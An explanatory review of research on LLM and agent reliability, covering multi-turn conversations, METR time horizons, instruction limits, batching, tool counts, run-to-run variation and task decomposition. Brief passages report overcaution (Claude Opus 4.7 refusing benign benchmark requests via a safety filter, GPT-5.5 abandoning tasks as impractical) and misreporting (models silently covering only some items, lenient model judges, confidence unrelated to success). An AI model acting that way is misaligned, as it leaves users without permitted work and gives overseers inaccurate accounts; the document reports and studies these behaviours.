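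The transcripts suggest that the models went wrong because they often gave a complete answer before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept the earlier answer when new details contradicted it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In the running-sum task, by contrast, reasoning protected models from their own earlier mistakes, probably in part because each request was complete and unambiguous, so the model could start again from the inputs. In a conversation, the model's assumptions appear alongside the user's requirements, and the model can easily confuse the two.

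In an extra test, the simulated user restated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when it saw the same list with no conversation before it. The earlier wrong answers in the context account for the remaining 14 points. If the analyst thinks of three more requirements after the agent has drafted its table, she may get better results by starting a new session with the full list than by adding them to the old one.

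Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and only revealed the next piece. Real users can object to a wrong answer, which might help. But they can also wander off the subject or leave something out, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones.

Two papers from 2026 support the view that models still have the ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduced the drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to answer a request that came in pieces as they would have answered the complete request. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete requests. When the paper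 came out in May 2026, leading models still did worse on requests that came in pieces.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which makes them the closest thing to a test of how errors compound on realistic work. If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, the horizon at 80% success would be a little under a third of the horizon at 50%. The actual gap is wider. According to a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about five and a half to one. For the best public models of early 2026, the ratio was about eight to one.

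Differences between tasks can explain a ratio that large. Suppose that on half of its tasks an agent makes a fatal mistake once an hour on average, and on the other half once every hundred hours. Its 50% horizon would be about 3.4 hours and its 80% horizon about half an hour, a ratio of nearly seven to one. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon are consistent with this explanation.

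METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the ones it publishes, though they would be much shorter. Extending the fitted curve for a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% and a 90-minute horizon at 80% gives a 99% horizon of less than a minute. That number is not reliable, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon at 50% is little assurance for someone who needs nearly every run to succeed.

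The published horizons are themselves uncertain:

- METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports. Cotra works at METR and does not take the exact figure literally.
- METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Changes to the tasks and the testing software raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.
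- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Its November update added much longer tasks, and the figure of about a work week for the newest models comes from this extended set.

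Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant error rate per minute would not produce that flat stretch.

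OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work also show success falling much less with task length than compounding predicts. In October 2026, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If mistakes compounded at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would drop to about 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, compared with a predicted rate of about 5% for the longer tasks. However, researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over a long task only when it is unusually clear. OpenAI also notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so better choices about what to delegate could account for part of the improvement.

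The same records give a much lower figure at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At that success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, which is about 12 minutes by Naam's figures, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that automatically scored tests select tidy tasks and badly overstate what agents can do in messy real work.

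Some of the gap may come from the requests rather than the agents, and Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of several objections. If 15% of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible as stated, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might do that only on very short tasks.

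## Handling several tasks or many instructions at once

"Multitasking" can mean at least three things for a language model. An analyst may attach thirty rules about units, wording and layout to one summary. She may put forty reports into one prompt and ask the same questions about each. Or she may give one agent a spreadsheet, a web browser, a currency converter and fifty other tools. Researchers have mostly tested these separately, and a limit measured for one is weak evidence about the others.

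### Many instructions on one output

The formula for compounding errors also applies to instructions, again if failures are independent. A model that follows each instruction with probability *p* follows all *n* with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% each, it follows all of them about 60% of the time when there are ten and about 21% when there are thirty. This decline is sometimes called the "curse of instructions".

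Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the formula on writing tasks with up to ten rules and coding tasks with up to six, all of which a program could check. They first multiplied the success rates that models achieved with each rule on its own. With ten rules, that prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used the success rate for each rule alongside the nine others, the error was two points. The formula therefore works if *p* is measured with all the rules present, but *p* falls as rules are added. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

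The models' programs still passed their tests about as often, even as instruction compliance fell. When Harada and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge compliance, it passed 66% of the ten-rule responses, while the checking program passed 21%. An analyst who asks a model whether her summary follows all her rules may get a similarly generous answer.

IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, goes far beyond ten rules. The model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words, each in its exact form. Jaroslawicz and colleagues ran 20 models five times at each list length and scored the share of words that appeared. With 500 words, the best model included 68%. The models declined in different ways:

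- Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then fell off.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a roughly steady rate.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply at first and levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

The best models' results also varied more across their five runs as the list grew, while the weakest models' results varied little because they were almost always bad.

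The order of the list mattered most at medium lengths. When the list had 150 to 200 words, models missed words in the last third noticeably more often than words in the first third. There was almost no difference with only a few words, and the difference shrank again beyond 300 because models missed words throughout the list. Putting the most important rules first is therefore useful only for lists of medium length.

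A model could miss a word by omitting it or by altering it, for example writing "accountable" instead of "accountability". With longer lists, the misses were mostly omissions. On a 500-word list, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 words for each one it altered, while o3 and o4-mini altered a larger share of the words they missed. In the hospital summary, an alteration might be "not available" where the analyst wanted "not reported". A program searching for the exact phrase would count that as a failure, but a human reader would understand it.

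### Newer models and harder rules

These limits rose substantially within a year, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 rerun of IFScale by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Three of the original models produced much the same curves as before. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, though its score dipped once at a shorter length.

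Some failures were also new. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because certain combinations of words set off a safety filter. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance for reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

Arize concludes that developers can now give models very long and detailed instructions, though it acknowledges that including required words is only a proxy for following instructions. Two other studies from 2026 report much lower limits. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, such as an exact number of paragraphs and a word-count range, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

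| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably at 80 rules as at 10, about 60% of its essays would still have followed every rule. Writing the rules as bullet points, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference, and moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others. The fall to zero in the share of perfect essays may be partly due to the test's design, because dozens of required words could push a short essay past its word limit nearly every time.

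In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types. For example, a prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, with no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. The share of responses that followed every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models.

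GPT-5.5 can include 99% of 5,000 required words but often fails to follow seven rules, partly because the two studies score differently. It still misses about fifty of the words, so it would score zero if the report had to contain every one. The rules also differ in difficulty. Models rarely broke a ban on a particular word, even alongside many other rules. They always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40% of the time across the whole test. Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about words. Vasileva suggests that it falls most for rules that require a model to keep track of something throughout its response, such as a running word count.

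Some of Vasileva's rules are odd, such as requiring a sentence that correctly states its own length, and the average model followed even a single rule only 71% of the time. A limit of seven rules is therefore too pessimistic for rules like "use euros". But a two-page limit, a fixed order of sections and a fixed number of bullet points all require the model to track what it has written, and the analyst might well ask for all three.

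Remedies within a single prompt helped little. Asking the model to plan first did not consistently help. Having it check and revise its response, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle at most one or two more rules.

Models can also follow rules less reliably when the task is demanding. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Mittal that combined formatting rules with tasks such as chains of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for rules that applied to the end of the response. The rules could also reduce accuracy on the task, which for one model fell from 93% to 27% on school maths problems. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. That supports Anchan and Sen's untested prediction that their missing answer line would return if the instruction were placed next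 to the question.

### Many items in one prompt

Two 2024 studies found that putting a few problems in one prompt did little harm to performance. Son, Baek and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Inference*, used 25 tasks, each with two or three sub-tasks. Doing the sub-tasks in one call was on average 1.46 times as fast as using separate calls. Contrary to expectation, separating them did not improve the results. *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* used 6 classification and 12 reasoning datasets. Models made similar classification errors whether the prompt held one problem or several, and a problem's position had no obvious effect.

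The same paper found that models did consistently worse in two cases, even with five problems or fewer. One was when they had to list the numbers of the texts in a category instead of labelling each text. The other was when the prompt mixed reasoning problems from different sources. For the analyst, "label each hospital as in surplus or deficit" may therefore be safer than "which hospitals are in deficit?", although either answer would identify the hospitals in deficit.

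Models become less accurate when given hundreds of items at once. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on between 2 and 2,000 items at a time. The eight tasks were simple, such as deciding whether film reviews were positive and reporting how many were. The study used only items that every model had got right when given alone, so hard items could not explain the failures. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of items rose to somewhere between 20 and 100, and noticeably beyond 200. At 1,000 items no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 none reached 20%.

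Requiring an exact total is a harsh test because, as with the Tower of Hanoi, a small error rate can look like complete failure. At 99.9% accuracy per item, a model labels all 1,000 items correctly about 37% of the time. To measure the errors, Chen and colleagues had the cheaper and open models give an answer for each item before the total. In runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors, it got an average of five or six items wrong, which an analyst might tolerate in a large table. Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 wrong.

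The set-up probably made the largest batches look worse. Chen and colleagues capped each response at 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item in a batch of 2,000. At that size, their program could not read the format of nearly 30% of the outputs.

The models' output rarely included a warning that a batch was too large. In 171 of 4,620 runs it covered only some of the items, and only 27 of those runs included a suggestion to use smaller batches. The analyst's 400 cells are in the range where accuracy is already falling, so she should at least count the rows that come back.

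### Many tools and roles in one agent

A model learns about a tool from a description of its name, purpose and inputs. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up in which 58 of these descriptions took up about 55,000 tokens. That is as much text as four of the hospital reports, and it would be in the agent's context before the agent read any of them.

In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model with all the tool descriptions loaded picked the right tool from ToolBench, a public collection, 92.4% of the time when there were 15 tools and 78.2% when there were 640. With Alibaba Cloud's own tools, 752 or more descriptions did not fit in the context window. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) summarises other studies with similar findings, including one with up to 11,100 tools. Accuracy also falls when developers add tools that resemble the right one.

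An agent can instead search the catalogue and load only the closest matches. With 3,616 tools, the cloud paper's search method led to the right choice 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% and 70.6% for two earlier methods. Searching lets an agent use a catalogue that is too big to load in full, but it doesn't restore the accuracy the model had with 15 tools. The comparison with 15 tools is rough, since a larger catalogue may also contain more near-duplicates.

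The shortlist has to be short to make the model's choice easier. A search that returns most of the catalogue will nearly always include the right tool, so its success rate is high, but the model still has to choose from most of the catalogue. *The 99% Success Paradox* shows this with documents. When the model received 100 documents instead of 10, the search found the right one almost every time, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points.

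Anthropic estimates from practical experience that a single agent starts to struggle at about 15 to 20 tools. On ToolBench, performance fell 14 points between 15 and 640 tools, which is consistent with either a gradual or a sudden decline. Anthropic also says that letting Claude look up tools as needed can cut token use by up to 85% and improve its choice of tools.

There is less evidence about roles. Anthropic recommends separate agents when one job needs empathy, such as customer support, and another needs strict criticism, such as code review, saying that conflicting instructions make a single agent less consistent. It gives no measurements, and agents with separate roles have to hand work to one another.

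### Length or number

Adding instructions, items or tools also lengthens the prompt, so length could explain any of these declines. This is unlikely for instructions, because an IFScale instruction is one short line and 500 of them come to roughly 5,000 tokens, a length at which the same models had little trouble finding a fact. For items, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by padding each one with sentences such as "The grass is green". The padding more than doubled the length of the prompt but barely changed accuracy. Across all their runs, accuracy had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. Among prompts with the same number of items, length made no detectable difference.

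Chen and colleagues used padding that was easy to ignore, much like the neutral text that did little harm in Liu's retrieval experiments. Their results therefore don't show that long but relevant material is harmless, and they did not test extremely long inputs.

Wang and Sun did the reverse, according to Kutomanov's review. They gave models a stream of updates to labelled values, asked for the latest value of each label, and varied the number of labels while keeping the text the same length. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of labels grew. Llama 4 Maverick went from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. More labels mean more old values that could be mistaken for current ones, but also more answers to produce, so we can't tell from this result how much of the drop came from interference and how much from the extra work.

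Vasileva looked for interference between instructions by checking whether pairs of rules tended to fail together. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together), the average was 0.07. Most exceptions were pairs that depended on the same thing, such as two rules that both failed when the sentence count was wrong. Few rules seem to clash, yet each added rule cut the average chance of following any given one by about 8%. That looks more like a limit on how much a model can keep track of at once than a conflict between particular instructions, although Vasileva measured only outputs, not what happens inside the models.

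Chen and colleagues recommend choosing batch sizes by the number of items as well as tokens, but they did not test whether smaller batches solve the problem. A list of a thousand one-line ward records could be no longer than one hospital's annual report, but if their results carry over, asking for an exact count from the list is riskier than asking for ten facts from the report.

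## Different results on repeated runs, and contradictions within one output

The analyst's second run can treat the merged hospitals differently from her first, even with the same prompt and reports. Comparing the two runs won't show whether either run's summary agrees with its own table.

### Why two runs differ

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer.

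In practice, the output often differs between runs. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can control. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher.

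Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Changing the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition made all 1,000 answers the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

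Such differences may barely change an average, even when accuracy shifts on particular kinds of question. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, reports six runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero on 1,540 questions about long conversations, and the best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers. The first run had 1,200 correct answers and the second had 1,199, but the second was about a point less accurate on questions about time and about a point more accurate on open questions.

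Rewording a task can also change an agent's results. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task in their two benchmarks, then compared accuracy on the paraphrases and the originals. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where agents search the web and work with files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request leads to the same few actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to a different search.

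Early choices have a similar effect in long runs. If the agent reads about the merger before it builds its table, it may create one row for the two hospitals, and every later total will depend on that choice. If it reads about the merger afterwards, it may leave both rows in place. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with five developers of multi-agent systems over six months to learn how they trace such differences. The developers first compared what the agents had found by a given stage of each run, then looked at how the agents had got there. Two runs could reach the same stage through different sequences of agents and tools, so the developers had to search long logs by hand for comparable points.

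Runs can also follow the same plan but differ in the details. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 tasks, such as scheduling and data retrieval, for 1,140 runs in total. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inputs to those tools were less similar, at 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues found more variation in the order of actions, probably because many of their tasks were more open-ended. In the hospital job, two runs might both search the twenty-third report, one for "infection rate" and the other for "hospital-acquired infections", and only one might find the footnote.

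Tool failures can also make results less consistent. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made each call to a simulated service fail or stall with a probability of up to 60%. Three models nearly always still solved about as many tasks at least once in three tries, but the share they solved all three times dropped sharply.

### Measuring agreement between runs

*Claw-Eval*'s two measures have standard names. For a given task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent:

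pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so two agents can both score 80% even if one always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the other solves every task on 80% of runs.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | over 99.99% | about 17% |

Agent B is better if someone can check each answer and ask again, because it will eventually solve almost any task. Agent A is better for unattended work, provided its user knows which tasks it can't do.

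The example also shows why pass^8 can't be calculated from an average success rate. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries (the paper writes this as "pass@8"). If it had a 61% chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 2% on all eight tries. GPT-4o must therefore have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others. The same paper analysed 23,392 runs and found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became more complex.

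Estimating pass^k takes many runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average. The unbiased method considers every possible group of *k* observed runs and calculates the share of groups in which all runs succeeded. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, the simple method puts pass^5 at 33% and the unbiased one at 22%. The unbiased method needs at least *k* runs, so the five runs per task in Rabanser and colleagues' study are too few to estimate pass^8 this way. Five successes in a row are also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run would achieve them about a third of the time.

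Extra runs don't make up for having too few tasks either. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 results as independent, but 7.3 when they accounted for there being only 20 different tasks. If the analyst tests her prompt fifty times on two hospital reports, she learns how consistent its results are on those two but very little about the other thirty-eight.

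### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Besides consistency, their twelve metrics cover three other dimensions:

- *Robustness* is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
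- *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks operating rules and how much harm that does.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but reliability improved only slightly overall, mostly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Newer models do estimate their overall success rate better and break fewer rules, but on GAIA they are no better at telling which of their own answers are wrong. An analyst therefore can't rely on the agent's confidence to choose which cells to check. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a similar problem on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The agents'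 confidence tracked the number of error messages they had seen, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded.

Princeton corrected the formula for its consistency scores after readers found a mistake in it. The original formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so the score was the share of tasks with a unanimous result. That share was between 30% and 75% for the 14 models in the first version of the study. With the corrected formula and newer models added, the 15 agents on the tracker score between 0.55 and 0.87. A task now scores 0.36 if one run in five disagrees and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. A score of 0.87 therefore means the runs disagreed on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means they disagreed on about half or more.

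In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. One objection is that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They accept this in principle, but think that high-stakes work without human review would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that current agents are heading there. Another objection is that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend stayed linear, agents would be fully reliable within three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

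The scale of the score also makes the gap look wider than it is. The tracker's lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 17% but a reliability of 0.69, partly because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The highest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 75% and a reliability of 0.87. Between these two agents, the failure rate falls by a factor of about 3.3 and unreliability (one minus the reliability score) by about 2.4, so reliability still lags. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, so its results may not hold for long analyses.

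Two other studies found that better models mainly improved reliability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents find the causes of software failures, running each case three times. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. A single run with a weak model can be misleading, since one agent using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs.

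Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the open model Qwen before and after extra training on simulated business tasks such as bookings and banking support. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. With 20 attempts per task, however, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once, so the training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. In banking support, 69 tasks improved and 28 got worse.

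These results suggest that consistency can improve quickly on well-defined tasks with one right answer, like most of the analyst's 400 cells. They don't contradict Princeton's results on GAIA, where the tasks are more open.

### Do errors become more random as reasoning lengthens?

An agent can make the same error on every run, or its errors can vary. Suppose a hospital's true deficit is €10 million, and two agents are each wrong by €2 million on every run. One always reports €12 million, while the other reports €8 million on half its runs and €12 million on the rest.

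Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, separate these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first agent above and 1 for the second.

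Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared answers to the same question, grouping them by whether the model had reasoned more or less than usual. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer group were more random.

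A larger thinking budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So an unusually long answer may be a warning sign, but limiting the agent's reasoning would not obviously help. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged, which is the basic argument for voting over repeated runs.

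The study drew criticism for its broader claim that future AI failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. RobertM also argues that the summary overstates the effect of model size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

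Members of the team replied that two of their three comparisons of size or intelligence did show a clear increase. One is a survey of opinions about how intelligent and coherent various people, animals, organisations and AI systems are, and the other uses small models trained on an artificial maths task. In the third, which tested language models on real questions, larger models' errors became less random on easy questions, and stayed the same or became slightly more random on the hardest. The team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and revised their blog post.

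*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning itself makes models erratic. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The evidence best supports the modest claim that errors vary more between runs on questions that need long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tested this on models from 2025 and on tasks much shorter than reconciling forty reports.

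### Contradictions within one output

If an agent gives a hospital's deficit as €4 million in the table and €6 million in the summary on every run, neither study would detect the contradiction. The agent would count as perfectly consistent because its outcome never changes. The hot mess team said in its replies that it had not studied whether mistakes within a single transcript tend to occur together.

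The usual way to look for contradictions is to break the output into separate claims, each with a subject, measure, period and value, and compare the claims that cover the same thing. Comparing every pair is impractical because a table of 400 cells and a summary of 60 statements together contain more than 105,000 pairs. Grouping the claims by hospital and measure leaves a few dozen to compare. A program can then check whether the numbers match, whether the total equals the sum of its rows, and whether the ranking follows from the figures.

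Some contradictions are harder to identify. Two different deficits for one hospital may both be right if one covers the calendar year and the other the financial year. A sentence that calls a hospital's finances "stable" may contradict a table showing that its deficit has doubled, but deciding whether it does takes judgement. Developers can ask another model to judge, though it may be too lenient, as GPT-4o was when Harada and colleagues had it check compliance with their rules.

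The reliability studies of 2026 do not report how often long outputs contradict themselves. The nearest evidence concerns agents whose actions disagree with their records. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model. GPT-4o identified these violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as the judge introduces its own reliability problems.

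Longer outputs should contain more contradictions, if only because they repeat more figures. By the compounding formula, a 1% chance of error per restated figure gives an 18% chance of at least one mismatch among 20 figures and a 63% chance among 100. The chance per figure might also rise with length, because the agent has to find each number in a longer context. But it might fall, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, even when it is wrong.

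Researchers could test this by asking for the same forty facts in reports of two, ten and fifty pages and having a program count the mismatches. Each figure would have to appear the same number of times in every report, to separate the effect of length from the effect of having more figures to get wrong. Meanwhile, the analyst can have a program recalculate the totals and the ranking from the table, then check every figure in the summary against its cell.

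## Ways to give each part of the work a shorter context

Developers try to prevent mistakes by giving the model less to read at a time, in addition to checking its output afterward. Decomposition means splitting a task into parts and doing each part in a fresh, shorter context. Decomposition methods differ in what information each part receives and passes on, and several need only one agent. Researchers have mostly tested these methods for accuracy, and seldom for consistency between runs or compliance with instructions.

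### Reading in parallel or in sequence

When agents read in parallel, each sees the question and its own chunk of the input and returns a short answer. Another agent, often called the manager, merges the answers without seeing the original text. If each reader of a hospital report returns a row of 200 tokens, the manager reads about 8,000 tokens instead of 530,000.

Agents can also read the chunks in order, each updating a note and passing it to the next, and a manager then answers from the final note. A reader who learns from the note that two hospitals merged in June can interpret the shared ward correctly, which agents reading in parallel can't do. But the readers have to take turns, and if one leaves out a detail, the later readers and the manager won't find it in the note. The reader of the twelfth report also won't know about the merger if it first appears in the thirtieth.

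Two systems from 2024, Chain of Agents and LongAgent, were early attempts to read long texts with several agents. In Chain of Agents, each agent passed notes to the next, although some later papers, including *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026), class it as a parallel method. In LongAgent, the agents sent each other messages to resolve conflicting answers. It was meant to handle 128,000 tokens, which many models can now read at once.

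### Three sources of error

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways chunked reading can fail. The answer may depend on several chunks together, a reader may make mistakes within its chunk, and the manager may combine good answers badly. Smaller chunks can reduce the readers' mistakes but worsen the dependence between chunks.

Their example is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose the list is 2, 20, 30, 5, 9, 14 and two readers get three numbers each. If each returns the second-smallest number it sees, the manager receives 20 and 9 and cannot find the right answer, 5, because neither reader returned it. If each reader returns its two smallest numbers, the manager receives 2, 20, 5 and 9 and can find the 5. The method could still fail if a reader overlooked the 5 or the manager picked the wrong number.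 In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate model called the planner splits the text and rewrites the readers' instructions to make this kind of change.

They express the whole system's score, as a share of a perfect score, as a product of three ratios:

share of perfect score = *d* × *m* × *r*

- *d* (dependence) is the best score any manager could reach from perfect readers' answers, divided by a perfect score.
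- *m* (merging) is the actual manager's score with perfect readers' answers, divided by that best score.
- *r* (reading) is the actual manager's score with the actual readers' answers, divided by its score with perfect ones.

Suppose perfect rows from the forty reports would allow a score of at most 95 out of 100, because no row mentions the merger. The actual manager scores 90 with perfect rows and 81 with the rows it actually gets. Then *d* = 0.95, *m* = 90/95 ≈ 0.947 and *r* = 81/90 = 0.90, and their product is 0.81. Reading causes the largest loss here, so better readers would help more than a better manager.

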